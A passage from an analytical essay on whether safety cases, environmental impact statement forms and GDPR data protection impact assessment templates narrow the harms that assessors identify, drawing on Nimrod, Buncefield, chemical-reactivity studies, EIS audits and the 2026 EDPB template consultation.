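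Other specialists read the crash as a point in favour of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* cites Haddon-Cave's view that XV230 would have survived if people had prepared the case with proper skill and care. But he was comparing a careless safety case with a careful one, not with having none. Judging by the aircraft's history, a careless one may be no worse than none. The last of the three design flaws dates from about 1989, and work on the safety case began in 2001. For about 12 years, engineers had no safety case to narrow their thinking, and they still didn't remove the flaws. If anything, the safety case made someone more likely to notice the fire hazard.

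### An explosion that experts did not expect

Early on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, was filling from a pipeline when the systems meant to prevent an overflow failed. Petrol spilled from vents in the tank's roof and formed a low cloud of vapour that spread about 250 metres in every direction, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). The cloud exploded. The fire burned for several days, and 43 people were injured, according to the law firm CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*.

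Somebody had clearly thought of the overflow, since the tank had equipment to prevent it, but nobody had foreseen how violent the explosion would be. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* (2007) explains why the violence was so puzzling. Burning gas builds up pressure when it is confined, as in a building. In the open, the flame can still accelerate to a dangerous speed if obstacles make the gas turbulent, as the dense pipework of a chemical plant does. Most of the cloud at Buncefield was unconfined, and the depot had little such pipework. The expert group suggested that trees and undergrowth along a lane might have had the same effect. It also considered a detonation, in which the flame travels faster than sound, but found no clear evidence of one. After four meetings, the group still had no single explanation that fitted all the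 damage.

The experts concluded that no major hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated such a severe explosion. A competent engineer with a blank page would presumably have missed it too, which counts against blaming the form. The harm was unlisted, but there is little sign that the form narrowed what the assessors imagined.

Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2012), in *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters*, treat both Buncefield and the 2001 explosion at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse as *atypical scenarios*, accidents that deviate from what people normally expect and that standard hazard identification fails to capture. Paltrinieri, Oien and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, add that when sites left such accidents out of their safety cases, several similar events were already in the literature.

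### Why earlier explosions did not reach the lists

The investigation board at first accepted the common view in Britain that the explosion was unprecedented. It then learned of other explosions of large, unconfined clouds of petrol vapour, and its initial report described seven incidents of "some similarity". As far as the board could tell, nobody had investigated them thoroughly, so it could not say how similar they were. An accident that hasn't been thoroughly investigated is hard to turn into a checklist item, because nobody can tell the next assessor which conditions to look for.

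This can't be the whole explanation, because specialists already had some relevant evidence. FABIG, an industry group on fires and explosions, notes that investigators had attributed a 1970 explosion at Port Hudson in the United States to a detonation, and suspected another at Newark in 1983. Experiments in the 1980s had also shown that flames in similar fuels could accelerate until they detonated. Still, the experts who studied Buncefield for the board could not explain the explosion even after examining the damage. An assessor who had read about Port Hudson might reasonably have doubted that it applied to a British petrol depot.

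Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a new approach for the identification of atypical accident scenarios*, identify three general problems: people rate the risk of atypical accidents as low, they don't know about related events and early warnings, and the methods do not lead analysts to these accidents. Standard scenarios may also persist because, if every depot plans for the same worst case, people may dismiss an accident that doesn't fit as a freak event and leave the scenario unchanged. A template could then preserve a gap across a whole industry even if no individual assessor would have done better without it. This is a conjecture, but it fits the board's first reaction.

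As part of their remedy, the researchers proposed a checklist in *Towards a checklist for identification of atypical event scenarios*. They evidently thought the problem was what the lists contained, not the use of lists. But in another paper, the group concedes that better hazard identification is reactive and cannot catch events that nobody has experienced (Paltrinieri et al., 2012).

### Chemicals outside the regulators' lists

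In 1998 a reactor ruptured at a Morton International plant in New Jersey and injured nine workers. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, found that two relatively stable materials had reacted violently with each other. People disagreed about whether existing rules were adequate for such hazards, so the board decided to study the hazards nationwide.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found 167 serious incidents between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction got out of control. ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. chemical safety board* (2002) reports that 48 of these killed 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither of the two main federal safety rules covered, according to the CSB's *Two-Year Staff Investigation Points to Gaps in OSHA and Industry Standards*. One rule comes from the Occupational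 Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, and the other from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

According to the CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), OSHA chose the reactive chemicals for its rule from an existing National Fire Protection Association list, which rates the instability of substances from 0 to 4. OSHA included those rated 3 or 4. But reactivity often depends on the process, including temperature, pressure, quantity, impurities and whatever else is in the tank. A list of individually unstable chemicals will therefore miss two stable ones that are dangerous together, as at Morton.

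These hazards were excluded by a rule, which is different from an assessor overlooking them. The regulators' lists determine which processes a company must analyse under the rules at all. A company that uses only unlisted chemicals may never start a hazard analysis, however good its engineers' imaginations are. (Environmental assessors face a similar problem with scoping.)

The figure of "more than half" is also weaker evidence about the lists' effect than it might seem. OSHA issued its rule in 1992 and the EPA followed in 1996, so neither list could have misled anyone during the first 12 years of the study. The figure also doesn't account for how many sites used each kind of chemical. Suppose that 92 of the 167 incidents involved uncovered chemicals, and that ten times as many sites used uncovered chemicals as covered ones. A site with covered chemicals would then have been about eight times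 as likely to have an incident. The real ratio of uncovered to covered sites could be very different, but without it nobody can tell whether being off the list made a site more dangerous.

The board approved 18 recommendations in September 2002 and called on both agencies to regulate reactive hazards more tightly. Its report discusses several ways to extend OSHA's rule, including a new classification of highly reactive substances, coverage based on hazard evaluations, and safety cases, the kind of document that was then being prepared badly for the Nimrod. A year later, neither agency had decided whether to adopt the recommendations, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards* (2003). The board responded by repeating its call and publishing details of all 167 incidents.

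### Hindsight

According to a seminar slide from OSHA (2004), the study also found that in over 90% of the incidents, the information needed to prevent them was already documented and publicly available. The Oil & Gas Journal's *2-year staff investigation points to gaps in OSHA and industry standards* likewise reports that some companies were making too little use of the literature.

That is less damning than it sounds, because an investigator knows which two chemicals to look up. An engineer at a plant with 50 chemicals has 1,225 pairs to consider, before allowing for temperature or impurities. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the fault-tree experiments, demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in the 1970s.

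The same bias could affect judgements about the Nimrod. Baber told the inquest that the team would not have passed the aircraft as safe if they had known then what they knew now, but the same could be said after almost any accident. Haddon-Cave called the 1998 warning "very prescient", but there may have been equally gloomy reports about aircraft that never crashed. Some of his other findings are much less vulnerable to hindsight. The "Open" and "Unclassified" entries date from before the fire, and an adviser who signs off reports without reading them has done the job badly even if no accident follows.

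### Only the failures become accidents

Selection is a more serious problem than hindsight when we judge templates by disasters. When a form reminds an engineer of a hazard and the engineer fixes it, there is no accident to investigate. Suppose a group of plants has 1,000 serious hazards, assessors control every hazard they find, and one in ten of those they miss causes an accident. Every accident would then come from a missed hazard, whether the assessors had missed 100 hazards or 500.

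| Invented example | No template | Helpful template | Harmful template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards found and controlled | 800 | 950 | 700 |
| Hazards missed | 200 | 50 | 300 |
| Accidents | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Share of accidents from missed hazards | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An investigator who looked only at accidents would find, in every column, that the paperwork had omitted the fatal hazard. Each of the five accidents that remain with the helpful template would look like evidence against it, even though the template prevents three quarters of the accidents. The columns differ in their number of accidents, but a real investigator sees only one column and so can't compare them.

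The Nimrod case does not fit one of the example's assumptions, because the assessors found the hazard but did not control it. Its records are good evidence that listing a hazard does not ensure that it is controlled, and the chemical study is good evidence that a list of single substances can leave out dangerous combinations. But like other field records, none of the three can show what difference the form made.

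It is not obvious how to test whether safety cases work. *Safety Cases*, a review of the research on them, raises the question of which methods and settings would be suitable and feasible. Researchers could collect the hazard records of many similar plants before anything goes wrong, then check later near misses against them. Near misses are much more common than disasters, and they also happen at plants where the assessors caught the worst hazards.

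## What do environmental impact statements leave out, and is their format the cause?

An environmental impact statement records a project's predicted effects before the government approves it. Unlike accident investigators, researchers who study these statements can therefore also examine projects where nothing went wrong. Two large audits, one American and one British, compared the predictions with what happened and found very few effects that nobody had forecast. Yet researchers who read the statements for missing topics find that many barely mention human health or cumulative effects, which a project causes in combination with others around it. The two groups' different methods explain most of this apparent conflict.

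### Where effects enter and leave

The United States created the environmental impact statement (EIS) through the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in January 1970. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) explains that federal agencies must take a "hard look" at a project's potential impacts, but the Act does not stop them from approving a harmful one. More than 100 countries now have some version of the process.

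*Planning for Biodiversity* (Mandelik, Dayan and Feitelson, 2005) divides environmental impact assessment into three steps. Screening determines whether a project needs an assessment. Scoping determines which effects the assessors will study. The assessors then study those effects and write the statement. American agencies also publish a draft, collect comments from the public and other agencies, and respond to them in the final version.

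An effect dropped at scoping gets no fieldwork and may not be mentioned in the final document, so readers may never learn that someone raised it.

### A grid with 8,800 cells

One of the first scoping tools came from the US Geological Survey, at a time when agencies had little guidance on what a statement should contain. *A Procedure for Evaluating Environmental Impact* (Leopold, Clarke and colleagues, 1971) lists 100 actions, such as blasting or building a road, along the top of a grid and 88 features of the environment down the side. Each of the 8,800 cells stands for a possible effect of one action on one feature. The assessor picks out the important actions, usually about a dozen, and marks the cells where each could have a significant effect. The assessor then gives each marked cell two scores from 1 to 10, for the effect's size and its importance. A typical project should need only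 25 to 50 cells.

Leopold and colleagues tried the grid on a proposed phosphate mine in California, using only nine actions and 13 features. Blasting and truck traffic each scored 5 for the size and 10 for the importance of their effect on the California condor, a rare bird that ranged over the area. A reviewer could then ask the company to reduce those effects, for example by driving the trucks only at night.

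The Leopold matrix was meant as a reminder, and its designers warned that even its 8,800 cells might not cover every project. Ponce's *The Leopold Matrix for Evaluating Environmental Impact* reproduces the matrix's lists of actions and environmental conditions, both of which end with blank rows marked "to be determined". Food chains and the build-up of nutrients in water each have a row, while human health shares one with safety, between lifestyle and employment.

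The grid handles chains and combinations of effects less well. To avoid double counting, Leopold and colleagues advised users to concentrate on first-order effects. For example, if a mine's processing plant produces toxic waste, the user should record the harm to aquatic life under waste disposal or spills, not under "mineral processing". A user who forgets to do so leaves that harm out of the grid. And because every cell pairs one of the project's own actions with one feature, no cell naturally fits the combined effect of this mine and another.

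### Prompts to add and reasons to remove

The EU's scoping form addresses both weaknesses. The International Association for Impact Assessment's copy, *Scoping Checklist*, has 91 questions about the project, which the user answers with "yes", "no" or "?". Each of the nine main groups of questions has its own catch-all line, such as "Any other resources?", instead of a single one at the end of the form. A further group covers cumulative effects and later development that the project might encourage. Users are instructed to trace each effect to its later consequences. For example, extra run-off from a site can change a stream's flow, then its water quality, then its wildlife, and then the fishing.

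The U.S. Department of the Interior's checklist, *NEPA Streamlining Tips*, gives nine grounds for dropping an issue from detailed study, any one of which is enough. Some are sensible, such as removing an issue that duplicates another. But an agency may also drop a concern because it is too vague, such as a comment about "cultural impacts" that does not identify a specific effect on a community. An agency could therefore decide not to study a real harm in detail because the resident who raised it couldn't describe it precisely.

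Another ground for leaving out an effect is that earlier studies of similar projects have repeatedly found it insignificant. This saves a lot of pointless work, but it could also exclude effects that are small in each project but large in total, unless someone studies them together. Agencies may also rely on an earlier statement instead of repeating its analysis, and may then carry over its omissions.

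All nine grounds concern issues that somebody has already raised, so these omissions are not failures of imagination. The checklist includes an instruction for the agency to explain its decision or cite the earlier analysis for only three of the nine.

### Did the forecasts come true?

The political scientist Paul Culhane ran the main American audit, which appears in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). He randomly sampled 150 statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 projects to visit, including dams, highways, power plants and housing. The statements for those projects contained 1,105 forecasts, and his teams looked for evidence on 239 impacts.

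Many of the forecasts were too vague to check easily. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 contained numbers. For a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, the statement predicted only that local schools had enough capacity for the new pupils. The school had 300 pupils and had once held almost 600, so the forecast would have been right even if enrolment had almost doubled.

Culhane rated 69 of the 239 impacts, just under 30%, as close to the forecast or at least arguably so. Another 64 fell within the range of a vague forecast. Only 15 clearly contradicted the forecast. One concerned a housing estate in Virginia beside a police firing range. According to the statement, there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting the range, but in April 1983 a few dozen did, and some hit houses.

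In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), Wood, Dipper and Jones report a similar audit in Britain, which used site visits, interviews and documents.

| | American audit | British audit |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 29 | 28 |
| Forecasts in the statements | 1,105 | 865 |
| Impacts or forecasts rated | 239 | 488 |
| Rated close or nearly accurate | 69 (29%) | 383 (79%) |
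| Effects found that nobody had forecast | 3 | 6 |

The accuracy figures are not comparable, because the British researchers set aside forecasts too vague to judge, while Culhane kept many of these and gave them their own rating. The British 79% also leaves out the 377 forecasts that nobody could check. If all of those were wrong, the true share would be 44% (383 of 865), and if all were right, it would be 88%. Dipper (1998), in *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment*, reported preliminary results from eight British projects and found a lack of suitable data in all eight.

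### Could the audits find an effect that nobody forecast?

These percentages measure the accuracy of the forecasts, not their coverage. An audit that takes its list of effects from the statement can't find effects the statement omits. A statement that forecast three effects correctly and missed 20 others would score 100%.

Culhane knew this, so his teams separately interviewed 120 people familiar with the projects, about four per project, and asked about significant impacts that the statements had not anticipated. They found three, two of which were minor and beneficial. The harmful one came from a project to dredge Tacoma Harbour in Washington State, which may have stirred up toxic sediment.

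The teams also found five effects, four of them harmful, that the statements had mentioned but badly understated. In one case the Environmental Protection Agency had predicted an impact in its comments on the draft, and the Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for the project, flatly denied it. The impact then occurred, so the problem in this case was that the Corps rejected the prediction, not that nobody had imagined the harm.

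Finding only three missed effects in 29 projects is some evidence against severe narrowing. However, people living beside a new dam would probably notice unexpected flooding but would be much less likely to notice a decline in insects or a slight rise in asthma. The harm at Tacoma was discovered only because later studies found that the harbour's sediment was toxic. Agencies had so little data that Culhane's teams obtained just nine sets of biological measurements, and he concluded that the agencies knew too little about their own projects' effects. He also aimed for only about five years of data after each project, which is too short to detect many ecological changes and most cancers.

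The interviews revealed three unforecast effects but may have missed others. If they had a one in ten chance of revealing any given unforecast effect, three discoveries would suggest about 30 in total, or roughly one per project. If the chance was one in two, the total would be about six. Nobody has measured that chance, so it isn't clear from the audits which estimate is closer.

A British research group examined omissions more directly, in work that Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson describe in the same Environment Canada volume. The group set out to find out whether the methods used to assess four projects, including a steelworks and a reservoir, had identified every impact known to have occurred. But its brief covered only the natural, physical environment and excluded health, so even this audit could not have exposed a missing health effect.

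### What reviewers find missing

Other researchers list the subjects that a good statement should cover, then check which ones actual statements omit. Steinemann examined 42 American statements in *Rethinking human health impact assessment* and found that more than half did not mention health impacts. The rest typically estimated only the cancer risk from one substance over one generation, leaving out other illnesses, combined exposures and effects on later generations.

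*Integrating Human Health into Environmental Impact Assessment* (Bhatia and Wernham, 2008) reaches the same conclusion, but it relies partly on the same kind of count of 42 federal assessments, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmation. *Health Impact Assessment Practice and Potential for Integration*, a review of Italian proposals from 2008 to 2013, also supports it. Only 23% of the statements for road projects had a health chapter, while those for refineries, power plants and hazardous waste plants did have one. Italian assessors seem to have written about health where the danger was obvious.

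Mandelik and colleagues made the most detailed count of ecological omissions. They read 52 Israeli statements from 1995 to 2002, about 30% of those produced in that period.

| Subject | Share of statements mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Loss of habitat | 67% |
| Direct death or removal of plants or animals | 63% |
| Indirect effects | 40% |
| Structure and function of the ecosystem | 38% |
| Habitat broken into fragments | 25% |
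| Introduction of foreign species | 23% |
| Cumulative effects | 23% |
| Interactions within or between species | 15% |

Most of the statements discussed ecology only within one kilometre of the site. Only about a fifth of the new plant surveys took place in spring, when botanists can identify most species. The statements were strongest on effects visible on a map of the site and weakest on processes that run through an ecosystem or extend beyond the site boundary.

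An environmental impact statement may leave out a subject because the project has no effect of that kind. A new footbridge, for example, may not need a health chapter. But this probably explains only some of the gaps in the Israeli statements. The sample excluded projects inside towns and industrial centres, so most of the projects in it must have caused some habitat loss, yet a third of the statements did not mention it.

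Counting labels can also mislead. In *Precision of Impact Identification in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Reports*, Said (2002) found that only four of 473 impact descriptions in 50 Malaysian reports identified an impact as long-term. But only two identified one as direct, and nearly every project has direct effects. The writers evidently rarely used these labels, so the four long-term entries are weak evidence of what they had considered. Said also found that the reports neglected what happens after a quarry or factory closes. This is stronger evidence, because there the writers left out a whole stage of the project.

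The audits can miss any harm that left no trace in local memories or official data, while the reviews count some gaps that harmed nobody. Health effects and slow ecological change are hard to spot in interviews, which is probably why they look like large omissions in the reviews but hardly appear in the audits.

### How much does the form decide?

The best evidence that a form affects what goes into a statement comes from Israel. The environment ministry there writes a binding checklist for each project, setting out which issues to study, over what area and with what methods. Mandelik and colleagues scored each checklist and the resulting statement on the same 28 criteria, such as whether it referred to cumulative effects. The checklist's score alone accounted for 64% of the variation in the statements' scores. Adding the involvement of an ecologist, the share of the text devoted to ecology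 and the date of the checklist raised this to 81%.

Assessors therefore mostly studied what the ministry told them to study. There is similar evidence on a smaller scale from Malaysia, where Said found that about 90% of impact descriptions identified the source of the impact but few gave a location. He attributes the high share that identified a source partly to a rule that reports must present impacts in a grid against project activities.

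But both findings mainly concern listed harms, and neither study had a group working without a form, so they can't show that forms narrow the harms assessors imagine. According to practitioners and ministry staff, some ecologists in Israel raised issues missing from their checklist even though developers were paying them, but nobody counted how often this happened.

The correlation may also reflect pressure on the ministry. Statements based on checklists from 1999 to 2002 scored worse than those based on earlier checklists. Mandelik and colleagues suspect that developers' complaints about delay lowered the standard of both the checklists and the statements. In that case, political pressure reached the assessors partly through the checklists.

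Several facts count against the format as the main cause. First, the missing subjects were usually on the list. For decades, the federal regulations under NEPA defined effects to include health and covered indirect and cumulative effects, so the absence of these subjects is not a case of the template narrowing what assessors imagined. Naming a subject in law is not enough to get it fully assessed. *Analysis of Health in Environmental Assessments*, a review focused on Denmark, found that assessments still dealt mostly with environmental influences on health after the EU added human health to its rules.

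Statements prepared using different forms also have much the same gaps. *Issues and dilemmas in ecological scoping* (2005) compares its Israeli results with British and American ones. The three countries scope projects in distinctly different ways, but their statements have similar weaknesses on biodiversity, indirect and cumulative effects, and monitoring, so no one country's form can explain these shared weaknesses.

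People working without any form have missed worse harms. In another paper in the Environment Canada volume, Thompson and Wetzel review the 1853–1855 surveys for America's first transcontinental railway. The surveyors had no guidelines or set method, and their reports did not mention that the railway might help to nearly wipe out the continent's most important wildlife species. Their task was to find a route, not to protect wildlife, so this is hardly a fair test of working without a form, but it does show that having no form doesn't by itself make people look for harms.

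### Expertise, money and pages

Who writes the statements explains the omission of health effects better than the format does. According to Bhatia and Wernham, the process developed in environmental management agencies, whose staff and consultants usually lack health expertise and rarely ask health agencies for help. They had no guidance on which health effects to study or how. They often treated compliance with pollution limits as proof that a project was safe, although those limits don't address health effects that come through jobs, housing or neighbourhood design.

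The format may still matter a little. Some health specialists prefer to keep their assessments separate because they expect an environmental statement to cover only the health effects that fit its existing limits. Experience in Australia partly supports this concern, since combined assessments there have tended to favour effects that assessors can quantify.

Lack of money explains poor fieldwork better than it explains leaving a harm out entirely. Surveying genetic diversity for one building project would be slow and expensive, and Mandelik and colleagues doubt that it is worth requiring. But planners with digital maps can measure how a road would break up habitat at moderate cost and with little delay, and mentioning the problem takes only a sentence. The researchers call failing to mention it negligence, which seems fair for a new road through open country. There is a somewhat better excuse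 for neglecting cumulative effects. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements* attributes the limited attention they received in American statements to weak methods and procedures, not to a belief that they were unimportant.

Congress capped most American statements at 150 pages, excluding appendices, in 2023, too late to explain the older gaps. In Israel, statements that gave ecology a larger share of the text scored better, but long chapters were not always good. A tight cap could still widen the gaps if agencies first cut the subjects they understand least.

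Dobkin reports that lawsuits have expanded the scope and complexity of American reviews over time. California's courts have rejected assessments for failing to explain how extra air pollution would affect people's health. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that agencies need not study the psychological harm of living in fear of a nuclear accident, because the link to the physical environment was too remote. Everyone involved in that case knew about the fear, and the legal question was whether the statement had to cover it.

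### The law after 2025

The same is true of the case that has most narrowed American impact statements in recent years. A federal board approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court ruled that the board should have analysed the environmental effects of extra drilling at one end and refining at the other more fully, since both were reasonably foreseeable.

In May 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It held that NEPA did not require the board to consider the effects of projects separate from the railway in time or place, and that courts must give agencies substantial deference in such cases. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, add that agencies need not analyse upstream or downstream effects outside their control.

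In February 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality moved to repeal the government-wide regulations that had defined effects to include health and cumulative impacts, and it made the repeal final in January 2026. Agencies have been replacing those regulations with their own procedures. The National Environmental Policy Act still requires agencies to study reasonably foreseeable effects, but the council has pointed out that the Act does not use the term "cumulative effects". Agencies can still study the combined effect of several projects, but less in the rules prompts them to, and a court is less likely to object if they don't.

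One worked example in the EU's form is a development that needs large amounts of imported soil and gravel. The sample answer classifies the damage at the distant extraction sites as a significant indirect effect. An American agency assessing the same development could now treat those sites as separate projects and leave them out, even if its staff had thought of them.

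## Do data protection impact assessment templates narrow the harms considered?

American agencies can now leave out environmental effects that their own staff have foreseen, whereas European data protection law requires organisations to consider a very wide range of harms. A common worry is that many organisations still write mainly about hackers and leaks. The European Data Protection Board's draft form addresses this worry fairly directly, with a separate table for harms that occur when a system works exactly as intended. It is far less clear how much the form will change what assessors find.

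### What Article 35 requires

Before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, organisations notified regulators of their data processing; now they assess it themselves (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*). Under Article 35, a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must describe the processing, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's "rights and freedoms", and set out safeguards.

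The phrase "rights and freedoms" in the GDPR covers far more than database security. The regulation's introductory text lists discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation, among other harms.

Some kinds of processing always require a DPIA, such as large-scale use of health data. For other processing, the organisation has to judge whether a DPIA is needed, and it usually is if the processing shows two of the regulators' nine signs of high risk. If a project doesn't seem risky enough to need one, its harms might never be looked for, as with the chemicals that fell outside the American safety rules.

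The law also gives organisations a reason to keep their scores low. If a high risk remains after safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has eight weeks to reply, and another six in complex cases, so reporting one could delay a launch by more than three months. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona still received a fine under Article 35 after rating 14 of 17 risks as low. The scores don't show whether the club overlooked other risks.

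### Harms without a breach

Suppose a company that provides care at home tracks its carers' phones to plan their visits. The table lists some harms this might cause.

| Invented example | What went wrong with the system |
|---|---|
| A thief sees the carers' movements and learns when their homes are empty | Somebody gained access to the data |
| A carer loses pay because the record puts her at the wrong address | An error changed the data |
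| A carer cannot prove that he worked overtime | The company lost the data |
| Carers stop going to union meetings because their employer could see them there | Nothing |
| Carers with disabilities get fewer shifts because the software favours speed | Nothing |
| A remote village loses its service because the data show that visits there take too long | Nothing |

The first three harms correspond to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three classic concerns of computer security. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, built the risk pages of its older template around the same three concerns, which it calls illegitimate access, unwanted modification and disappearance of data. The template also has questions about whether the processing is necessary and how people can exercise their rights. But those questions concern compliance, and an assessor could answer them and complete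 all three risk pages without thinking about the union meetings.

Too little structure can also be a problem. Nwankwo (2021), in *Towards a Transparent and Systematic Approach to Conducting Risk Assessment*, reviewed European regulators' published guidance and found that most of it lacked clear, systematic criteria for identifying threats. He argues for a more uniform method adapted from general risk management. An assessor with vague guidance may well fall back on whatever they know best, which for an IT department is probably security, so a focus on breaches could come from the lack of a good template as easily as from a bad one. However, Nwankwo's argument rests on legal analysis, and he did not test what assessors find with different guidance.

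### How the new form divides up harms

The EDPB's template has one table for threats posed by the processing as planned and another for threats from faults, accidents and attacks. According to the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), the first covers "risks that exist even if everything works exactly as designed". The assessor then scores the threats from both tables together in a third table. The care company would have an obvious place to enter the union meetings and the lost shifts, and would have to score them alongside the threat from the thief.

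This is an improvement on a form whose only risk pages concern security, but the table for faults and attacks gives the assessor more help than the table for harms by design. The note above the faults and attacks table lists three kinds of security threat that the assessor should "at least" consider, the same three as on the French form. The table for harms by design has no such minimum, and its column headings suggest where a threat might come from, such as the purpose of the processing or a poor design, but not what the threat might be.

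The EDPB's explainer does give examples for both tables, including linking data, identifying people and inaccuracy, and it directs assessors to the GDPR's own list of possible damage. An assessor who works only from the form will miss these prompts, and even one who has read the explainer may not benefit much. In the unpacking experiment described earlier, an example changed people's estimates only when it appeared in the question itself. That experiment measured probability judgements, so it is only weak evidence about what people would think of while filling in a table.

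The words "at least" leave room for further threats, and the assessor can add as many rows as needed. But an assessor in a hurry could still fill in three rows and stop. Once enough organisations have used the form, researchers could easily count how often people treat the minimum as a target.

The scope statement helps only with omissions the assessor knows about. The care company might write that it excluded payroll because another DPIA covered it, and a reader could check that the other DPIA exists. But the assessor cannot report leaving out a harm they never thought of.

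### Safeguards before risks

The assessor has to list the measures that support compliance before reaching either table of threats. These include measures for eight data protection principles, such as fairness and accuracy, and for five groups of individual rights. Only one of the eight principles concerns security. The form may therefore draw assessors' attention more to legal compliance than to breaches, and they could mistake a lawful system for a harmless one. Environmental assessors made a similar mistake when they treated compliance with pollution limits as proof that a project was safe.

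This order was already in the regulators' 2017 guidance. PANELFIT's *Is there a standardized method for carrying out a DPIA* describes that guidance's seven-step cycle, in which existing measures are the third step and risks to people are the fourth. The order has a rationale, since assessors need to know whether the data are encrypted to judge how likely a leak is. But the Dutch auditors who had just completed a clean checklist became more lenient about a separate problem, and a long list of safeguards might reassure data protection officers in the same way.

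The section for the views of data subjects, the people whose data the organisation processes, comes after the risk scores and the action plan. Where appropriate, the organisation must report their opinions or those of their representatives, and if it did not involve them, it must explain why. In the example, the carers would be much more likely than the software team to mention the union meetings, but a company that worked through the form in order would hear from its carers after it had finished looking for harms.

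Organisations don't have to work in that order. The EDPB recommends reading the whole template before starting and lets organisations analyse risks by any method they like. It describes the form as a way to record the most important results, "a minimum amount of information". A team could therefore list possible harms with some carers on a blank page before opening the form. The template would then probably do little to narrow their thinking, but a team with a deadline might skip that discussion.

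### People outside the data

The last row of the invented example fits the form badly. Villagers who have never used the care company can lose their chance of getting a service even though the company holds no data about them. Article 35 begins with risks to "natural persons", meaning everybody, but its list of what a DPIA must contain refers to risks to data subjects. The EDPB uses the narrower term in the headings of its impact columns.

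The EDPB treats benefits more broadly than harms. When assessors judge whether the processing is proportionate, it asks them to compare the potential benefits "for the data subject and collectively" with the impacts on data subjects. The care company could therefore count cheaper care for the whole region as a benefit without counting the village's loss as a harm. A conscientious assessor could still mention the village, but one who didn't might be following the legal definition rather than failing to imagine the harm, much as with the distant gravel pits that an American agency may now ignore.

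### What respondents asked for

The board consulted the public on the draft from 14 April to 9 June 2026. In early December 2026, the EDPB's consultation page, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment*, still described the final version as forthcoming. Once it is ready, national regulators are to adopt it as their only template or make their own templates compatible with it.

The form could also become compulsory. *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, a note by the law firm Matheson, explains that under a proposed EU reform the board would prepare a common template and the European Commission would adopt it by a binding act. This proposal may not make it into the final law. If it does, any gap in the form could affect assessments across the EU. At present, an organisation with a different template may catch harms that others miss.

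Several industry groups complained about the amount of work:

- The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation on its Template* (2026) calls the draft overly complex and duplicative, and argues that parts of it go beyond Article 35.
- IAB Europe's *Response to the public consultation on the EDPB DPIA Template* (2026), from the online advertising industry, also considers it too complex for many organisations.
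- DOT Europe (2026), which represents internet companies, wants the form to remain voluntary so that organisations can keep methods that already work.

These groups' members would have to fill in the form, so they have an interest in a shorter one. But one version of the complaint is relevant to narrowing. BSA, a software trade group, argues that the draft puts format ahead of substance and that organisations may treat every section as equally important. Describing servers and contracts would then leave them less time to look for harms. The audit experiments give this some support, since the auditors whose form produced the most evidence were the least worried about serious weaknesses.

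Other respondents wanted more detail. *Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society’s contribution to the public consultation* (2026) criticises the tables on the legal basis for processing for resembling a tick-box exercise, and proposes separate questions for each legal ground. It also proposes replacing "etc." and loose lists of examples with more exhaustive lists, to make assessments more consistent and easier to compare.

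More exhaustive lists would probably help assessors find more of the listed harms, but assessors could mistake a long list for a complete one. Removing an "etc." might make very little difference, since the students in the fault-tree experiments took so little notice of a similar warning. It would still remove one of the few signs that the list may leave out some harms.

CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, thinks the value of a template depends less on the form than on the quality of the analysis, proportionate documentation and clear governance. If that is right, a longer list or a shorter form would do little on its own to help assessors find unlisted harms.

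### A form built around rights

*Data protection impact assessment in the European Union* (Kloza, Calvi and colleagues, 2020) presents a template designed to avoid box-ticking. Assessors must justify every choice, including any decision that something does not apply. They must also assess risks to rights and freedoms, while a separate assessment of data security is a supplementary technique.

| | EDPB draft | Brussels template |
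|---|---|---|
| Harms from faults and attacks | Three threats named as a minimum | Data security assessment is supplementary |
| Time for hearing from people affected | Reported near the end of the form | During every phase |
| People outside the organisation to hear from | Data subjects or their representatives | Also people whose data are not involved, and experts |
| Space for unlisted matters | Open rows in the risk tables | "Other" rows in most of the preparatory tables |

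The villagers fit into this template because its table of people to involve has a row for individuals who are not data subjects. The assessors also consult the people they involve on each step as it happens, including whether the scope is right, so an objection from the carers could still change what the company studies.

The template has its own gaps, because the table of rights that sets the scope does not name equality or freedom of association. It names privacy, expression, religion and a few others, and ends with a row for other fundamental rights. At that stage, only this catch-all row would cover the lost shifts and the union meetings, and people tend to underrate such categories. A later step may still raise both issues.

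The method also takes a lot of work, because it has 11 steps and assessors have to plan their time, budget, expertise and consultation. Kloza and colleagues expect users to adapt the template to their own sector, and warn that no template is a substitute for critical reflection. They describe what the design is meant to achieve but report no test of whether people who use it identify more harms.

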